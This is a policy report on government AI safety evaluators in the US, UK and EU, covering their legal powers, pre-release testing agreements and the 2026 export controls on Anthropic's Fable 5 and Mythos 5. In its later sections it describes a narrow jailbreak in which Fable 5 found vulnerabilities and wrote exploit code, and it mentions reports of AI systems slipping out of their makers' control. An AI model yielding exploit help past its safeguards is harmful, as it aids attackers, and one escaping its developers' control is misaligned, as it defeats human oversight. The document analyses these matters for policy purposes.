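# Government bodies that evaluate AI safety: their roles, their authority, and how developers gain recognition

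## What government AI evaluators are and where their powers come from

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test AI models, or supervise the companies that develop them, for risks to safety and security. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Commission's AI Office (EU AI Office). The EU AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, while CAISI and UK AISI get access before a model's release only if the developer agrees. In the United States, other parts of the government hold the power to keep a model from its users. When the Commerce Department used that power in June 2026, lawyers doubted that the law allowed it.

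A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, though laws and orders define the term differently. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. Most frontier models are general-purpose models, but many general-purpose models are much less capable. Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its public release. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a model do what its developer meant to prevent, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one.

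### Why governments test AI models

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company. It has the training records, the results of internal tests and versions of the model that run without safeguards, while customers see only the finished product. Private evaluation firms narrow this gap, but large AI companies can limit these firms' access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

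Security agencies became involved in AI because of the kinds of harm it could cause. A model that finds software flaws for a company's defenders can also find them for an attacker, and a model that helps a biologist may help someone who wants to make a weapon. A third worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot readily stop it. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", according to its mission statement on the NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The statement gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not list loss of control, although the Associated Press reports that President Trump's call in September 2026 for AI companies to police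 themselves followed reports of AI systems slipping out of their makers' control.

Government officials who work on weapons and cyberattacks also have classified knowledge that companies lack about what a real attacker needs, so they can judge whether a model's answer supplies it. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that the centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings and that evaluators from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently provide models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure everything a model is able to do, including what its safeguards would block for an ordinary user.

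### Testing, standard-setting, certification, supervision and punishment

News reports often say a government body "oversees" AI, which can refer to five different activities. Developers need to distinguish them because a body that does one may have no authority to do the others.

One recent test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same procedure might yield a useful material or a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. In most cases, the models answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale does not publish the questions because a model trained on them could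 score well without the underlying skill. A DualChem score is a finding about a model, and even a worrying one does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything.

A standard specifies how to do something or how good the result must be. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for public comment on draft guidance, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Such guidance can make different laboratories' tests comparable, but developers may ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding.

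Certification is a formal statement by an authorized party that a product meets a standard. CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office do not certify frontier models. When a developer announces that CAISI has tested its model, the test had no pass mark, and readers can learn from the announcement alone only that it took place, not what the result was.

Supervision is continuous and rests on a law. The supervisor can ask a company for documents, examine how it works and require changes, with or without the company's consent. Punishment requires a breach of a legal duty. A poor test result is not in itself an offence, and a company whose model does well in every test can still commit one, for example by withholding documents that a supervisor is entitled to see.

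In US car safety, one public body carries out nearly all of these activities except certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press uses as a comparison for AI, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can also order recalls and seek civil penalties, while manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US has no equivalent body for frontier AI. CAISI tests models and helps to write voluntary guidance, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, assesses models' cyber capabilities. When the Congressional Research Service published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026, Congress had not yet decided whether to require any testing before release.

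### Where the authority comes from, and what happens when a developer refuses

CAISI and UK AISI depend on voluntary agreements, as does the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued in June 2026. The order invites developers to submit their models and disclaims any licensing requirement. If a developer declines, its model goes untested and can still be released. The Congressional Research Service warned of "coverage gaps" if major developers stay out, and noted that NIST's earlier agreements had not included every frontier company. Agreements are fast and flexible, since the two sides can settle technical details that no legislature would get right and change them when the models change. But the terms can also shift with the government of the day. NIST said in May 2026 that existing agreements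 had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

Under a statute, a developer can be punished for refusing an evaluator's demands. The AI Act lets the EU AI Office require documents and access to a model, and the Commission has been able to enforce those demands since 2 August 2026. As Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in the extreme case the Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Sector regulators, which oversee fields such as medicines, vehicles or finance, also work under statutes, but these usually apply to an AI model only through the product or service that contains it.

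A regulator with statutory power will not necessarily use it. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and the pool of independent experts able to assess them as even smaller. A developer that refuses to give EU regulators access faces a legal risk, but the size of that risk depends partly on how many staff the regulators have.

Governments can also use national-security and trade laws written for other purposes. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and red-teaming results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In June 2026 his administration used export-control law for a much harsher measure.

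On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg, which obtained his letter, reported in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that day. Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

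The law probably does not reach that far. The rule that treats a disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export applies to the "release" of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Commerce would probably answer that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival puts a vast number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rule does not treat handing over the version of a program that a computer runs as a release, even though someone can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

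The two sides also disagreed about the cause. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. A senior official cited in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's reaction when the government raised its concerns. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

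Trade powers don't require the developer's cooperation, and they worked within hours. But neither the company nor the public could see what test the model had failed or what would satisfy the government. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that this should happen through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. That criticism of the method seems right, even if the security concern turns out to have been sound.

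The episode also raises doubts about how voluntary cooperation with CAISI is. CAISI cannot punish a developer that refuses, but it belongs to the department that sent the letter. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this influences developers.

| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | Can compel access? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST, US Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | No | No |
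| US National Security Agency | US Department of War | Executive Order 14409 | No | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| UK AISI | UK science and technology department | Voluntary agreements; no statute | No | No |
| Typical sector regulator | Ministry, or independent | Statute for its sector | Usually | Often, within its sector |

The NSA's row covers only its role in assessing AI models. The "yes" in the last column for the EU AI Office means the Office can intervene against a model, but developers do not need its permission to launch one.

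### How the bodies arose and what their names signalled

The British and American institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both were named the AI Safety Institute, and they later ran a joint pre-deployment test, which NIST lists in its past news. Other governments and developers could see from the shared name that this was a common scientific project. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, the year the AI Act became law, so the Office had a statute to enforce almost from the start. It has kept its plain administrative name.

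In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change reassured people in the UK who feared the institute would regulate speech. It was probably also aimed at the new US administration, which disliked the language of AI safety.

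The American change in June 2025 was blunter. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Lutnick as saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, because it worked through voluntary agreements and guidelines. The change signalled to American companies that they should expect help from the centre, and to foreign governments that Washington would oppose their rules. The centre still had the task of testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST's slides for an advisory committee (March 2026) list its focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

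The second American renaming resulted from a government-wide change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its new mission statement closely matches the tasks the Commerce Department gave it in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The audience this time was the American public. The *Hindustan Times*, in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, described the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

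A change in who directs the centre's staff may matter more than the new name. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect closeness to the president to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's.

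## Having a model tested by the US centre

A developer that wants the US government to test a model before release normally starts with CAISI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Without a common contact, a developer might have to negotiate with each of the several agencies that want to know how a frontier model could help an attacker. The centre remained part of NIST (NIST, 2025). It also writes voluntary guidance and helps industry draft voluntary standards.

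The centre also measures the competition with China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In NIST's 2025 release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". American developers can therefore expect the centre to be friendly, but an office whose results help promote American models may find it hard to publish a damning report on one.

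### The agreements

The centre signed its first agreements when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each memorandum set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would also work together on research into evaluating capabilities and risks, and reducing those risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding.

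On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bringing the number of major American developers with an announced agreement to five. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the two older partnerships as "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs".

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total includes assessments made both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by developer or say how many different models it covers.

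NIST's two announcements describe the agreements only in outline. They do not state how long before release a developer hands over a model, how long the testers may keep using it, or which other agencies may see the results. They also do not state whether the developer can comment on a report before others read it, or what happens if testers find a serious problem shortly before launch. A developer entering talks with the centre would do well to settle these points in writing, because it cannot look up what its competitors agreed to.

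### What happens during an engagement

Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access to an unreleased model. The company wants to protect its model, and the government may not want to reveal its test questions, which can show what officials know about weapons or where they think defences are weak. CAISI is working with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source software for computing on data that organisations cannot share with each other. According to NIST's *Announcement* of their research agreement, the partners will study how to run rigorous evaluations while keeping the model, the data or the test itself confidential. Because this is still research, the centre may not yet be able to offer such an arrangement for a frontier model.

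Developers often give the centre a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. This version is more dangerous than anything they sell, because anyone who stole or misused it would not face the filters that protect the public product. The security of the testing environment therefore matters as much to the developer as to the government.

Some of the work may then move into classified settings, although CAISI is in charge of *unclassified* evaluations, according to its mission statement. Evaluators from other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from across government. Classified testing can make problems harder for the developer to fix, because engineers without the right clearances may learn that a model gave an attacker useful help but not which question prompted the answer.

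The centre gives the company feedback after the tests. In 2024 the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to change anything. Outsiders have little evidence of how useful this feedback has been. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable. They list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately.

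The agreements continue to apply after a model is released. Developers update their models and users discover new jailbreaks, so a result from before the launch can go out of date. CAISI can also test a released model without an agreement if it can obtain the model like any other user. In 2025 it tested models that DeepSeek had already released, and in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

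### What a developer gains and risks

The main benefit is that experts can find a flaw before the public or an attacker does. CAISI is small, but Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend. A company could hire a private evaluator instead, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what role government testing has if the largest developers do so. It has a role partly because CAISI can draw on classified knowledge and doesn't depend on the developer for fees.

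A developer that wants federal customers has a further reason to know the centre's methods. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to assess AI tools. Smith (2026) explained in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that the centre will supply ways to measure performance and security on USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI products, and help with guidelines for testing before deployment. Smith mentions no rule that favours companies whose models CAISI has already tested, so their advantage is familiarity with the tests.

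OpenAI, at least, appears to value its relationship with the centre. In June 2026 it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI also has an interest in who does the testing, because a civilian advisory office is an easier partner than security officials who might judge a model too risky and slow its release. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in the *Hindustan Times*, cites AI analysts who named such delays as a possible worry for companies.

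Taking part in testing does not protect a developer from the rest of the government. Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic switched it off, and the centre's director had reportedly been briefed on its technical capabilities. Yet the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision, which senior White House and cabinet officials argued over among themselves. No law obliges federal officials to heed the centre's evaluations. Information from a test could therefore reach officials who want to restrict the model, and a reassuring result may not stop them.

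A good result may also bring no public credit. The executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary testing framework, which the administration finalised by early August and has kept confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework doesn't require the government or the companies to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but readers have no other source for either claim.

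A developer that declines to work with CAISI can still release its model on schedule, but it loses CAISI's feedback and an early chance to explain the model to people in government who understand the technology. Losing that chance could matter if other officials become alarmed. CAISI can still examine the model after release, but any flaw it finds will already have reached users.

### Money, leadership and the halt to public reports

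CAISI has a regular budget of $10 million a year and is also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years, so Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff. CAISI now has agreements with five major developers and has to choose carefully which models to test and how deeply.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to the Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after about three months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director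 within weeks. CyberScoop received no further explanation of why he left. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still in that role when the Associated Press reported on the centre in November.

The halt to public model assessments is probably the most serious weakness for outsiders. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Commerce Department had already taken the May announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements off its website without explanation. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White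 House had ordered the removal.

The reason given for the halt has weakened over time. The administration finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, and members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. There is a reasonable case for withholding some results, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. That does not justify withholding every finding, and CAISI had previously published comparisons of models without releasing all of its tests.

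Some information about the centre's work is public. Scale AI published the DualChem chemistry results from its partnership with the centre, and CAISI still issues guidance under its new name, including NIST's recent publication on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. A developer can therefore still learn how the centre thinks testing should work, but it is much harder to find out what the centre has concluded about a particular American model.

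### Who the centre answers to

In November 2026, the Associated Press described an informal reporting line from the centre to the White House, which added a new concern. The agency's two sources spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to judge because there may be no public order defining who can direct the staff.

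Critics fear that the centre's work could be politicised. An official close to the president could alter findings, but could also steer the centre away from testing a favoured company's model, or delay a report. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects more broadly that the administration now treats model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. As a result, he argues, risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights get less attention.

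The events of June give some support to the view that the centre will gain standing instead. Transformer found that CAISI played only a minor part when the administration restricted Anthropic's models and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. People with direct access to the president had far more influence. If the centre's staff report to the White House, their test results may reach those people before they make such decisions. The centre is less certain to get more money, because Congress controls its regular appropriation.

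The critics have the stronger evidence so far. The White House had removed a director and halted the public reports before anyone described the new reporting line, so political control over the centre is more than a hypothetical risk. The promised gains in influence and funding haven't happened yet. They still could, but the centre could gain influence and become less independent. The critics' case would be much weaker if the centre resumed publishing, including findings that embarrassed American developers.

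### Bills to put the centre into law

No statute sets out CAISI's current responsibilities, so an administration can more easily change them or leave them unused. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked through in the last week of June 2026, would write them into law. The bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed, and order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that if the bill passed, the centre could do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better". The bill had not passed when Transformer described it in July.

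A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had not introduced the draft by July, and most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state laws. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

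Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. A move would bring different pressures. The War Department, for instance, has expertise in military uses of AI but is also a potential customer for the models. Moving CAISI would not by itself give it the power to demand a model, and Transformer describes no such power in either bill.

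Five Democratic senators have asked for a statute that covers more than the centre. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that, in a letter of 3 August, they asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models and to work with Congress on a public framework for evaluating them. As well as a legal argument, they made a commercial one, that some customers will choose a Chinese model if they fear that an American one could disappear after a secret government process.

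## When the US government can delay or halt a release

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models before release. The order gives no official the power to delay or halt a release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls that, in effect, cut off every user in the world from two models. A developer planning an American launch has to consider both the order and export controls, which rest on different laws and involve different officials.

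### What the order sets up

The order's testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside them. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a classified benchmarking process for testing and scoring models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

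Under the White House order, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, helped design the process, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director consults about a particular model.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers may not know beforehand whether their model meets the criteria, because the criteria are classified. The public also had no chance to comment on them, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Developers can ask the government about a model still in development, but the order sets no deadline for the answer.

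If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which receive the model early partly to help strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order calls for protecting the developer's confidential information and intellectual property during this period but leaves the terms to the framework.

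Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on section 3, but section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days or let details of it leak, the developer would have to rely on a contract or another law in court.

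### How the 30 days work in practice

Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027. If it offered the government the maximum 30 days of access before release, access would begin on 30 January. The NSA would have to decide before then whether the model is covered, and the developer should ask for that decision several weeks ahead. If the developer and the government agreed on 10 days instead, access would begin on 19 February.

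The order counts the period back from the release to partners, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't specify how long partners should have the model before everyone else. If the public launch in this example were on 1 April, the government could have had the model for 61 days by then. If a developer planned no partner stage, the order would provide no date to count from.

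The order also has no procedure for a bad test result. If testers found something alarming on 20 February, they could tell the developer and ask for a delay, and the developer could refuse. In June, before the framework existed, the government similarly asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners after the company had shown it GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI as cautioning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

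### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, a White House official told Semafor. A few days later, the White House was preparing to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had not yet seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. People familiar with the plans told Politico that it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones.

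The administration has resisted attempts to make the framework public. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But by early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined in writing to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished at that time.

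This secrecy affects developers unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published. A large company that attended the briefing can plan its release around the terms, while a smaller one has to decide whether to take part without knowing them.

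Critics also object to how much the order leaves to one agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order involves other agencies in setting the threshold, but they are also part of the government, and the NSA's director makes the final designation. The agency might miss a dangerous model, or it might label a harmless one as covered and draw its developer into an unnecessary review.

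The order also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. With early access to a strong model, a security company can find flaws before its competitors do. Without criteria, a company that the government leaves out cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked political connections.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. But they depend on the Department of War, which includes the NSA. The proposal would therefore add a second technical opinion that is less protected from government pressure than from developers. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based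 on what an organisation does. Publishing them would cost little and reveal almost nothing about the tests.

There are serious arguments for keeping some of the process secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what new models can do. A government would want to keep that knowledge private because it could help with cyberattack and defence. However, the column says there is probably little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. Publishing the tests would also spoil them, which is why Scale AI keeps the DualChem questions private.

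These arguments justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the length of a review, the developer's right to respond or the rules for choosing partners. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but warns that hiding everything else invites suspicion of cronyism. It says the same of refusals, because nobody outside the government can check whether it had a technical reason for deciding that a model is unsafe. A case of this kind became public in June.

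### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic released both models, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and get help the model should have refused. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. A Commerce official later declined to confirm or deny that he had.

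Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The licence requirement applied even to foreign nationals on the company's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed online. The company later explained that it had cut off American customers too because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

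Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained under control. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

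On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms this, and an update records that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In a post on X that appears in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He used the word "approve" although the president's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any system of permits.

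#### The government's reasons

In his first letter, Lutnick named a danger but offered no evidence for it. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reported the concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. This is plausible given Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, with safeguards that keep those abilities from the general public, and someone had just bypassed one of those safeguards.

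Officials also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when they passed on Amazon's concerns. If that is true, the case for a quick order is stronger, because raising the concerns informally had not worked. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

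#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and the result minor. In its tests, older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. A group of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic also said that the flaw was not a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and that nobody had found one.

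More broadly, Anthropic objected to the standard for recalls, arguing that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a product over each narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had also spent the weeks before launch testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private firms.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the flaw itself. It gave details of its comparison and named the models, while the government has published nothing that contradicts it. The comparison shows that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it can't rule out that someone with more time would have found something worse. An official responsible for security might reasonably have wanted a fix before a foreign intelligence service started looking. That would justify urgency, but it doesn't explain why the government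 gave the company no written account of the problem.

#### The fix and CAISI's test

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing assessments, so Anthropic is the only source for this claim. If its account is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 already had when Commerce restricted it. That would be hard to reconcile with Kessler's description of the order as the product of a careful evaluation, unless CAISI formed its view only after 12 June.

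In return for the withdrawal of export controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to Lutnick's letter, as reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In its own statement, Anthropic also offers designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

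Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. If officials adopted a similar scale, developers could at least predict which flaws might provoke an order.

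### Whether export law covers access to a hosted model

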